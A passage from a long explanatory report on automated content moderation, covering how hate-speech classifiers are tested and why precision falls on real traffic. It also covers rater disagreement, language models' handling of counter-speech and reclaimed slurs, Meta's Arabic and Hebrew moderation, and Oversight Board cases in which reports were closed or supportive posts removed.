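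| The recovery comment's first sentence, followed by encouragement to self-harm | "It's a year today since I last hurt myself. If you're where I was, please talk to someone." |
| "That's the dumbest argument I've read all week. What do you expect from a woman?" | "That's the dumbest argument I've read all week. Did you even open the book?" |

The changes are small so that a classifier can't succeed by reacting to a single word. The harmless version of the threat keeps the violent word "beat", and both birthday messages contain "queer". The remark about the gay teacher can go into the test only after the platform has decided that its rule forbids it, because until then the pair has no right answer.

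The score is more informative if a pair counts as passed only when the classifier gets both comments right. A filter that deletes everything containing "queer" gets one comment right in the tram pair and one in the birthday pair. It scores 50% by comment, which makes it look mediocre, but zero by pair, which better describes a filter that can't tell the two meanings apart.

One pair of each type is not enough. If a classifier fails on a share e of some type of comment, the chance that it gets n of them all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. A classifier that fails on a quarter of these comments will therefore pass a ten-comment test about 6% of the time, but will almost never pass a test of 100. The comments should also vary in wording, since a hundred copies of one template test little more than a single sentence does.

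HateCheck contains only English sentences, each without a conversation around it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten other languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. A platform that wants to test reclaimed words in such a language has to write the sentences with people who use those words. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a good score shows that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, but not that it will work well on real hate speech.

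### Why precision falls on real traffic

About half of the texts in the audit's datasets are hateful. The share is far smaller on a real platform, so at the same error rates, a smaller proportion of the flagged comments would be violations.

On Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. In a test of 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless comments, these error rates produce 3,955 correct flags and 165 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. In the worked example, only 200 of the 10,000 comments break the rules. At the same error rates, Perspective would flag 158 of those 200, but also 323 of the 9,800 permitted comments. Precision would drop to 33%, making two out of three removals wrong, because there are 49 permitted comments for every violation.

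Even this calculation probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because it assumes that comments on the platform are as easy to judge as those in the test. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the auditors' overall figures include only texts on which every labeller agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the ambiguous comments on which a classifier is most likely to fail. The polite remark about the gay teacher, for example, might have been excluded.

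A random sample of the platform's own comments fixes both problems, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 violations, too few to reliably estimate how many the classifier misses. A platform therefore needs a random sample to estimate wrongful flags and a separate collection of known violations, including implicit ones, to estimate misses.

### When the raters disagree

All these error rates depend on the labels being correct. Hartmann and colleagues checked the labels by reading a sample of the errors. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, and that between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses were harmless. They couldn't decide on a judgement or a cause for at least another tenth of the errors in most cases. Some of the errors counted in the audit are therefore disagreements about the label.

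*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures how disagreement among raters affects a classifier's score. Tests usually collect several people's labels for each comment and keep the majority label. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that also calls it toxic is scored as correct, although four raters think it is wrong.

Some of those four may simply have slipped, so the researchers first separated mistakes from real differences of opinion. They used a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments in which some raters had unknowingly labelled the same comment twice. For comments with a six-to-four split, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If a rater departs from her usual opinion with probability p, two of her answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.291 gives p ≈ 0.176. The share s of raters who usually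 consider the comment toxic then follows from

0.6 = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p,

which gives s ≈ 0.65. So after allowing for slips, about a third of the raters still disagree with the label.

Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against these individual opinions instead of the majority's. The AUC of a leading model from Jigsaw's public competition fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority, which would be perfect under the usual method, scored only 0.734. The real model was therefore already close to the best score any classifier could reach on this dataset. Training it to match the majority better would have made almost no difference to how many people agreed with it.

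The imaginary classifier's recall was 0.494. About half of the individual "toxic" judgements were about comments that the majority found acceptable. These are often borderline comments that hurt some readers but that most people would leave up.

The exact ceiling is uncertain, since it rose from 0.734 to 0.806 when the researchers used a different statistical method to estimate the raters' slips. Jigsaw also asked people whether a comment was toxic, which is partly a matter of taste. A platform asks whether a comment breaks a written rule, and trained staff might agree about that more often. But Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reports Gordon's worry that stricter definitions may only make raters suppress their real views to give the expected answer.

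Some disagreement between raters is also less serious than it looks. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments with their context, raters gave identical answers in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected mistakes and counted different answers as agreement when the raters accepted them as equally right, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. A test that allows only one right answer can therefore exaggerate disagreement between raters as well as hide it.

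A platform can at least keep each rater's label instead of only the majority label, so that it knows who disagrees and can choose whose judgement should count. Stanford HAI describes a later system from Gordon's group, called jury learning, in which moderators pick the mix of people whose labels the model should follow. Their choices changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

### Language models on the hard cases

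Large language models have made clear progress on counter-speech. In December 2020, Perspective correctly classified 27 (16%) of HateCheck's 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that MiniMax, another Chinese language model, correctly classified 146 of 173 sentences of the same kind (84%). When it made errors, its explanations identified the sentence as a quotation, but it still counted the quoted words against the writer. A platform that reads only the explanations might conclude that the model understands counter-speech, so it needs to check the verdicts too.

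Different models can also give very different scores to the same sentence. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, and ran them through seven systems. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation endpoint to 0.943 on Mistral's.

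These gaps overstate the disagreement between systems. Some scores are a classifier's confidence and others are a language model's rating on a scale, so 0.6 from one system may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. A platform would set a different threshold for each. The study does show that a platform can't switch systems and keep its old threshold.

The same researchers tested slurs in friendly sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, Mistral's endpoint and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, treated the slurs as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether that is an error depends on the rule being applied, and the two systems may have been right under Meta's ban on describing people with slurs.

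Reclaimed slurs remain much harder. *Policy Over Purpose* used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and at least five members of the affected community labelled each post. The paper compared these labels with the classifications of Perspective and eight newer systems using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the three slurs combined, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

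The accuracy figures made these results look better than they were. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The same definitions made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, Google's open moderation model, improved when the researchers added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language. But its harm scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so the change was partly equivalent to raising the threshold for flagging posts, and it increased the risk of missing real abuse.

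The study's sample is small, its raters did not always agree, and models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 are well behind the current ones. One of the worst results came from WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The evidence is still strong enough that a platform should test a general-purpose model on its own users' posts before assuming it can handle reclaimed slurs.

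The audit's high miss rates for implicit hate are a reason to test for it, but they don't describe the services a platform can buy today. OpenAI has since replaced the model the auditors queried with omni-moderation. Perspective is about to close, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help in moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues warn that all such services can change, so before buying from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a platform should find out which version is on sale and run its own paired comments through it. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

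## Why borderline harm is left up

When a platform finds that its classifier misses some kind of harmful comment, it has to work out why. Some comments stay up because the rules permit them. Others break the rules but may stay up because of their wording, the surrounding conversation, the language they are written in, or the way software handles reports. Nearly every remedy also removes or hides some harmless comments.

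### Hateful meaning without hateful words

Slurs and threats are easier for a classifier to recognise than implicit hate, which consists mostly of ordinary words. Hartmann and colleagues cite a sentence from the ToxiGen dataset that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It names no race, and most of its words could appear in a biology textbook. Such sentences help explain why the services in the researchers' audit missed more implicit hate than open abuse.

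Coded language is a kind of implicit hate that depends on a meaning outsiders may not know. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which the nonprofit sent to the Oversight Board in October 2026, describes it as seemingly neutral words, symbols and images that express hateful messages. Many of the codes CyberWell has documented repeat old stereotypes about Jews.

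Banning a coded word is a poor remedy. If people use a word 10,000 times a month and 50 of those uses are coded, deleting every use removes 9,950 harmless comments to catch the 50, a precision of 0.5%. A language model can consider the whole sentence, but CyberWell doubts that models reliably interpret codes, or humour and disclaimers that disguise hate. A model told to look harder for hidden meanings will also sometimes find them in harmless comments, such as a gardener's complaint about weeds.

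### A comment judged apart from its thread

The comment "Best thing for it is a box of matches" is advice under a photograph of rotten fence panels, but a call for arson under a photograph of a hostel for refugees. A classifier that receives only the comment has to give it the same score in both cases. That score will probably be low, since people say this about rubbish far more often than about occupied buildings.

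The remedy is to score the comment together with the original post and the replies above it. If the platform uses a language model, it adds this thread to the prompt along with the policy and the comment. The comment about matches might then score 0.05 under the post about fence panels and 0.90 under the post about the hostel.

Now suppose someone answers, "You'd burn down a building with children in it?" Scored alone, this reply might get 0.30. If the model raises the score of every comment in a hostile thread, the platform could delete the objection along with the call for arson. Before switching to thread scoring, a platform should put the same harmless reply into a friendly thread and a hostile one and compare the scores. It will have to write these tests itself, because HateCheck's sentences have no conversations around them.

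Giving a whole thread one score takes less computation than scoring each comment, but it is less precise. If 4 of 30 comments break the rules and the platform deletes the thread, 26 of the 30 removals are wrong. It is safer to use the thread score to send the conversation to a reviewer, who can pick out the four.

### Harassment made of many comments

If a stranger writes "Thinking of you!" to someone forty times a day, no single comment breaks a rule. A platform that acts only on comments scoring 0.90 or higher for toxicity will leave up all forty if each scores 0.05. The harm comes from the number of messages and who sends them, and the text of one message doesn't show either.

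A platform can count the messages between two accounts, but most pairs with a high count are friends. Suppose that on one day there are 1,000 pairs of accounts in which one person sends the other at least twenty messages, and that 50 of these cases are harassment. Acting on all of them would be wrong 95% of the time. If the platform counts only pairs in which the recipient has never replied, and this leaves 45 of the harassers and 20 of the others, precision rises to 45 out of 65, or 69%. The other 20 might be fans writing to a singer or customers chasing a refund, so the platform would do better to limit how often an account can write to someone who doesn't answer than to delete the messages.

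Counting each account's messages fails when the harasser changes accounts. In the Polish case described below, the person who appealed told the Oversight Board that the poster had harassed transgender people before and had opened a new account after a suspension. Counting by account also fails when forty people each send one message. Counting messages per recipient would detect this pile-on, but four hundred voters who each write one angry comment to a councillor would look similar, and they have a right to complain.

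### Languages with weaker classifiers

A classifier misses more violations in a language with few labelled examples or poor labels. Overall recall can hide this. If a platform catches 800 of 1,000 violations in English and 5 of 50 in a smaller language, its overall recall is 77%, although its recall in the smaller language is only 10%.

The best-documented case concerns Arabic and Hebrew. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. The Oversight Board later asked Meta for an independent review of whether it had moderated the two languages without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR (2022), which interviewed staff and affected people and reviewed Meta's internal data, individual removals and account restrictions.

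BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. Meta had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech but no Hebrew one, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the crisis. More Hebrew violations therefore stayed up. But Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. It also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

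BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because it is less common and Meta trained the classifiers on decisions by reviewers who might not understand it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers probably knew both the language and the setting. At the peak, cases rose up to tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

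The wrongful removals had other causes too. Meta's rule against praising dangerous organisations follows American terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The rule had no exception for praising Hamas as the government of Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break it and face its heavy penalties. An outsourced worker also copied a term from a United States Treasury list into a block list, which hid #AlAqsa from search results even though many people were using it to refer to the mosque.

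BSR concluded that Meta's bias was unintentional. It acknowledged that its evidence had limits. Nobody knew how common violations were in each language, so a higher removal rate in Arabic might partly reflect more violations. Meta also had no measure of missed violations, so the finding that it left up violating Hebrew posts is less certain than the finding that it wrongly removed Arabic ones. The Hebrew finding is still plausible, because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had to rely on reports and a depleted staff.

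### What Meta has changed since

In September 2023, Meta (2023) marked one of BSR's 21 recommendations, on Hebrew classifiers, as complete. The next month, Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. Meta had also lowered the confidence its software needed before suppressing hostile speech in the Palestinian market, from 80% to 25%. The imbalance that BSR described had returned on Instagram.

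Meta (2024) then reported it had added Hebrew moderation resources after the attack. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. In its final update, Meta (2025) said it expected the new system to reduce errors, but gave no error rates from before or after.

The update counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that Meta had already met by September 2022. Meta's definition of "completed" also covers partial implementation. Meta dropped BSR's proposal to track how much hate targets each group, such as Jews, Muslims or gay people, because it had other priorities. Without that count, Meta can't tell whether it misses more hate against one group than another.

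Campaigners say that the Hebrew problem persists. *Meta’s Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza* (Abukhater, 2025), written for the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, draws on several thousand hand-checked cases of hate and incitement, many of them in Hebrew. Meta removed many of these posts after 7amleh reported them, which suggests that they broke its rules and that its software had missed them. But a collection of missed posts can't show what share of Hebrew violations Meta misses, and 7amleh is a party to the dispute.

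### Reports that software closes

Users can report comments that the classifier misses, and Meta now relies on user reports more than it used to. Three Oversight Board cases show how a report can fail.

The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* concerns a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, which a Facebook user posted in April 2023. The caption was a pun that encouraged trans people to kill themselves, and above the caption were the words "spring cleaning" and a heart. The user's profile said "I am a transphobe".

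Eleven people reported the post twelve times. Meta's software gave the first hate speech report low scores for severity and virality (how widely the post had spread) and closed it. It then merged the later hate speech reports with the first one as duplicates, which closed them too. In all, software closed ten of the twelve reports.

The other two reports, made under the rule on suicide and self-injury, went to human reviewers, who both found no violation. Three users appealed. One appeal went to a reviewer, who upheld the earlier decision, and software closed the other two. Meta removed the post and disabled the account, which had several earlier violations, only after the Board took the case.

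Software did not send the hate speech reports to a person, and the human reviews that did take place also failed. Meta said its reviewers had strictly applied its internal guidance, which treats an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept rather than on people. Meta later reasoned that a concept can't kill itself, so the post must have been about people. The Board asked Meta to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group. Experts told the Board that curtains were not a recurring code for trans people, so a list of known codes would not have caught the post. The Board also suggested using the poster's profile as a signal when ordering the review queue, which would take reviewers some time but would not remove anything by itself.

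The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes a failure later in the moderation process. In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a cartoon meme that disputed the number of Jews murdered and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial five weeks later. Users reported the meme four times before the ban and twice after it.

In May 2023, a reviewer looked at one of the two later reports and wrongly found no violation. Software closed the other under rules that Meta had introduced in 2020, when the pandemic reduced its human workforce. Those rules shortened the queue by closing reports that did not seem high-risk. The person who had complained in May appealed, but the rules were still in force more than three years after the pandemic began, and software closed the appeal before anyone read it.

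Meta did not require reviewers to record why they left a post up, so the Board could not find out what went wrong in May. Reviewers also labelled violations as hate speech, with no separate label for Holocaust denial, and Meta had no figures on how well it enforced the ban. The Board asked Meta to measure how well it enforced the ban and to confirm publicly whether it had ended all its pandemic rules.

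In the case of the faked video of the Scottish councillor, which the Oversight Board decided in September 2026, nobody at Meta read the two users' reports or appeals. The video might have stayed up even if someone had. When the Board selected the case, Meta's specialists examined the video and decided that it broke no rule.

Both people had also reported the video as bullying. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, Meta's bullying rule lets private individuals report unwanted manipulated images of themselves, but does not give adult public figures this protection. The Board found the violation under the hateful conduct rule, which neither report had mentioned. A platform that checks a report only against the rule the user picked will miss such violations, and users can't be expected to pick the right rule. Checking every reported comment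 against all the rules takes more time and creates more chances to remove something by mistake.

### What it would cost to read more reports

Merging duplicates saves a great deal of work, and the Board called it reasonable at Facebook's scale. But merging makes everything depend on the first decision. Suppose each report has a 20% chance of reaching a person. If the software considers twelve reports separately, the chance that at least one gets through is

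1 − (1 − 0.2)¹² ≈ 93%.

If it merges them, the chance stays at 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because the software would score the same post similarly each time.

Treating every report separately also rewards organised campaigns. Twelve people who dislike the tram comment could almost guarantee that a reviewer reads it, and each review carries some risk of wrongful removal. Even a widely seen post may not get a human decision. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) describes a post with over 100,000 views that 209 users reported. Meta sent one report for review, and the decision to leave the post up was automated.

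The number of reports relative to a post's reach is a better signal. The Board counted this as a warning sign in the Polish case, where eleven people reported a post that had fewer than 50 reactions. A platform could merge reports but reopen a case when an unusually large share of viewers complain. If reopening only sends the post to a reviewer, a reporting campaign against a harmless comment wastes reviewers' time but does not directly delete anything.

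### Being told that a comment broke no rule

The person who reported the Holocaust meme told the Board it was "quite frankly shocking" that Instagram had left it up. Research reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues suggests that such reactions have lasting effects, and that people feel less safe and trust a platform less when it leaves harmful content up. Another study they cite found that people were more likely to question the fairness and accountability of AI moderators when the content was ambiguous. An automated "no violation" decision is therefore likely to persuade people least when the comment is borderline.

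This research concerns moderation failures in general and does not separate the harm done by a comment from the harm done by the message that it broke no rule. Still, a platform can avoid making that message worse than necessary. If software closed the report because the comment had few readers, telling the reporter that the comment breaks no rule is misleading, since nobody has judged it. The platform could instead tell the reporter that nobody has reviewed the comment and let them explain what it means.

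### Giving weight to the target's own report

The target often knows things that neither the software nor a bystander can know, such as whether the man who writes "Thinking of you!" is her brother or someone she has asked to stop. A platform can treat her report as extra evidence. Suppose that 5% of a certain kind of ambiguous message break the harassment rule, and that recipients report 40% of the violating messages but only 4% of the others. The chance that a reported message is a violation is then

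(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 34%.

The target's report raises the probability of a violation about sevenfold, which is a good reason for a person to review the message. But if the platform removed every message of this kind on the report alone, about two in three removals would be wrong. Some people would report a critic or a former partner out of spite, which would push the share of correct removals below 34%.

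A report from the target can't help in every case. The Polish post attacked trans people as a group, so it had no single target, and a platform has no reliable way to check which of the people reporting it are trans. Requiring the target to report also puts the burden on someone who may never have seen the comment or may be afraid to complain.

### Filters that users set for themselves

Many platforms let users hide comments that contain words they choose, or limit who can comment on their posts. These filters don't require a general rule about what is harmful. One woman can hide comments about her weight without deleting them, while another who welcomes the jokes can leave them visible.

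Word filters are weakest against the harm that classifiers also miss. A list of insults would not hide the polite remark about the gay teacher, because the remark contains no insults. A filter for "gay" would hide it, but would also hide most of what a gay man's friends write to him about his life. A filter for "queer" would hide the birthday greeting unless he exempted his friends. Filters based on the sender work better against repeated contact, because a stranger's fortieth message is easy to recognise whatever it contains, but they also block strangers who mean well.

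Comment filters have greater drawbacks when the platform, rather than the user, sets them. In October 2023 Instagram was moving some comments with the Palestinian flag to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. Meta told The Intercept that it did this only where the flag appeared in offensive contexts that broke its rules, but the reporters saw hidden comments that contained only emojis. 7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023) reports that Meta also changed the comment settings in the region that month so that only friends, or people who had followed a page for more than 24 hours, could comment. A user who chooses that setting accepts a smaller audience in exchange for some peace, but many Palestinians were trying to reach as many people as they could.

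Filters also leave the comment visible to everyone else, so hiding the Polish post from one trans reader would have done nothing for the next. A filter that hid the threat about the bus from the woman it was aimed at would leave her unaware that someone planned to hurt her. A platform that offers filters still has to check hidden comments for threats and warn the people they target.

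## Why supportive speech is removed

A classifier that misses abuse phrased in ordinary words may also flag harmless comments that contain abusive words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors occur because software classifies comments by their vocabulary instead of by what they do. They tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on harmful comments and harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system separated the two less well than a native speaker.

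### How a word becomes a warning sign

A classifier treats a word as a sign of abuse if the word appears mostly in the abusive examples it learned from. Suppose a training set has 500 hateful and 500 harmless comments, and "gay" appears in 60 of the hateful ones and 12 of the harmless ones. Going by this word alone, the chance that a comment containing it is hateful is

60 / (60 + 12) ≈ 83%.

On the platform itself, perhaps 200 of 10,000 comments contain "gay" and 10 of those break the rules, so the true chance that a comment containing the word breaks the rules is 5%. The training set overstates this chance because of how researchers collect the data. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers typically search for keywords that occur alongside harmful content and then label the results. A search for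 slurs finds plenty of abuse that also contains "gay", but few of the comments in which gay people talk about their jobs or weddings.

A training set can also reflect the habits of very few writers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a collection of tweets in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist examples and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones.

Modern classifiers consider the whole sentence, but a strong association with one word can still outweigh the rest. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested did far better on harmless swearing than on reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because the models saw plenty of friendly swearing in training but very few friendly slurs. This explanation is inferred from the scores, but it fits them well.

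Moderation systems can hide a post because it names a group, even when it contains no slur. For months, Instagram hid posts with hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from users who had its sexually suggestive content filter on, which is the default for teenagers, according to User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months*. Meta said it had restricted the terms by mistake, the Latin Times reported. Either a classifier or a hand-made list could have caused the mistake, since both can associate a group's name with sexual content.

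### Repeating a slur in order to answer it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Cats purr" uses the word "cats", while "'Cats' has four letters" mentions it. The woman on the tram mentions a slur, because she is reporting what a man called her. Counter-speech often mentions harmful language too, because it is hard to rebut a claim without repeating it. For example, one reply in the data that Gligorić and colleagues used repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy and traces it to medieval stereotypes.

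Researchers tested whether models could distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it, on hateful statements paired with replies by human experts. When asked directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. The researchers also tested whether models would label the replies as hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of them, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. GPT-4 made this error more often when it had failed to recognise a mention. On replies to hate and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it had not recognised as mentions, compared with 4.5% of those it had.

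GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 12% of the replies defending Jewish people and 9% of those defending people of colour, compared with roughly 1% of those defending women or migrants. If a platform removed the flagged replies, people who answer antisemitism would lose a larger share of theirs than people who answer sexism.

Replies containing quotation marks were wrongly flagged more often, although the marks should help. GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies to hate that contained them and 7% of the others. The 29% seems to rest on only seven replies, but replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, at 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. Tone also mattered among replies to misinformation, where angry ones that called a claim "fake" or "lying" were wrongly flagged less often than patient ones with words like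 "please" and "correct".

Models newer than GPT-4 recognise more counter-speech, but people also fail to recognise it. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records a story. The belt commemorated the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted the American army officer who set up the first federal boarding school of this kind.

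The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision describes how one classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech, with little confidence. A second predicted that many people might see it, so the system sent it to a reviewer instead of deleting it, which was a sensible use of an uncertain score. The reviewer removed the post as hate speech, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal, although the artist had written that the belt's sole purpose was to raise awareness. No user had complained about the post. Meta could not explain why both reviewers were wrong, but it had instructed reviewers in internal guidance to lean towards removal when a writer's intention was unclear, and had given them little help in recognising quoted hate.

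### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Drag queens often insult one another affectionately, which linguists call mock impoliteness. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes describe this as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. The researchers ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and found that it scored many of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

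The comparison measures toxicity scores, not removals. A white nationalist who writes politely will get a low toxicity score even from a tool that works as designed. Newer systems also misclassify friendly uses of slurs, and in *Policy Over Purpose* their classifications matched community members' judgments only slightly more often than chance.

One reason is that community members disagree with each other. The posts in that test come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), for which 21 people judged posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. On a scale where 0 again means chance agreement, agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a slur against gay men and 0.21 for the b-word. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and received no training, so other groups might agree more. Still, a platform cannot treat the answers of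 one Black reviewer and one gay reviewer as the views of their communities.

The annotators judged each post twice, once assuming the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the writer did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements for writers outside the group.

A writer who explains himself can still lose the post. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture published pictures of Arabic words that people use against effeminate men. The caption said that the writer did not condone the words, had suffered abuse with one of them, and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) traces five reviews by five different people:

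| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report for nudity | Leave up |
| 2 | Report for sexual solicitation | Remove as hate speech |
| 3 | The writer's appeal | Restore |
| 4 | Report for hate speech | Remove as hate speech |
| 5 | The writer's second appeal | Uphold the removal |

All five reviewers spoke fluent Arabic, and they made all the mistakes. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the case and asked for another review. The Board observed that employees are more likely to notice posts in English and posts from accounts with many American followers.

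### Dialect

African American English is a variety of English with its own vocabulary and grammar. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that annotators of well-known hate speech datasets labelled it offensive more readily than other English, and that models trained on those labels repeated the bias. Sabadin and colleagues report that tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive". In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same tendency in all five.

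Researchers making such comparisons usually don't know who wrote a tweet, so they estimate its dialect from its words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) did this with a model built from 60 million tweets. If the tweets that the model assigns to African American English also differ in subject or contain more insults, some of the extra flags may be correct. In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets' wording was the same, so differences in subject or insults can't explain the change, and part of the original gap came from annotators misreading the dialect.

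Annotators' labels also vary with their own views. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on their labels would tend to remove harmless posts written in African American English and leave up anti-Black abuse.

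Researchers have since tried to remove the bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to spot abuse while penalising it for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced wrongful flags on African American English, with only a small effect on the detection of hate speech. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested several commonly used tools (Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three programs that score sentiment) and found that most were still biased against expressions from the dialect. Two of their four datasets were transcripts of spoken interviews, where there is little reason to expect abuse.

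### Recovery and grief

If most of a self-harm classifier's training examples containing "hurt myself" broke the rules, a recovery comment containing the phrase will score high. Posts about grief raise a similar difficulty. "My brother took his own life last spring and I still set a place for him" mentions a suicide and expresses love for the person who died, and a post that glorifies suicide might do both. The two differ in whether the writer treats the death as a loss or as something to admire.

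It is hard to say how often platforms get this wrong. The test sets described so far all concern hate or toxicity, so a good score on HateCheck doesn't measure how a system treats people in recovery. A platform would have to write its own pairs, ideally with people who have recovered and with bereaved families.

Some supportive posts disappear because platforms restrict everything on a subject. According to Fortune (2024), Meta said in January 2024 that it would hide posts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers, even when an account they follow shared them. Meta said it wanted teenagers to have experiences suited to their age. Under such a rule, software doesn't have to distinguish posts that encourage self-harm from posts about recovery. The rule may protect a thirteen-year-old who would be upset by even a hopeful post, but it can also hide a comment about recovery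 from a sixteen-year-old who is still hurting herself and chose to follow the person who wrote it.

A third kind of post asks for help, rather than encouraging self-harm or describing recovery. Deleting a comment like "I keep thinking about hurting myself and I don't know who to tell" hides it from friends who could respond. Even when correctly detected, such a comment calls for a response other than deletion, such as sending it to someone trained to offer support.

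### Health images

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed it without human involvement. The rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness, so the error was the software's alone. The classifier had correctly detected nudity, but the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision found that it had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese on the picture. Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post in December, after the awareness month had ended.

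The company then improved its detection of such text on Instagram. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. That is about 80 a day, a light load for a company of Meta's size. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers kept or how many awareness posts the software still deleted.

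Meta has still removed some supportive posts that its own exceptions allow. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concerns 15 posts from October and November 2024, including drawings of symptoms, pictures of mastectomy scars and personal stories. Meta had removed all 15 and restored them once the Board asked. Fifteen cases can't establish an error rate, but these were easy cases under Meta's exceptions, and the users' appeals had not reversed the removals. The Board had earlier asked Meta to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals. Meta declined, saying that people already review most of these appeals.

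### Reports of violence

Software has difficulty judging a photograph of a bombed street because the same image can illustrate a news report or a celebration of the bombing. Text about armed groups is no easier to judge, because posts that condemn a group name it, just as posts that praise it do.

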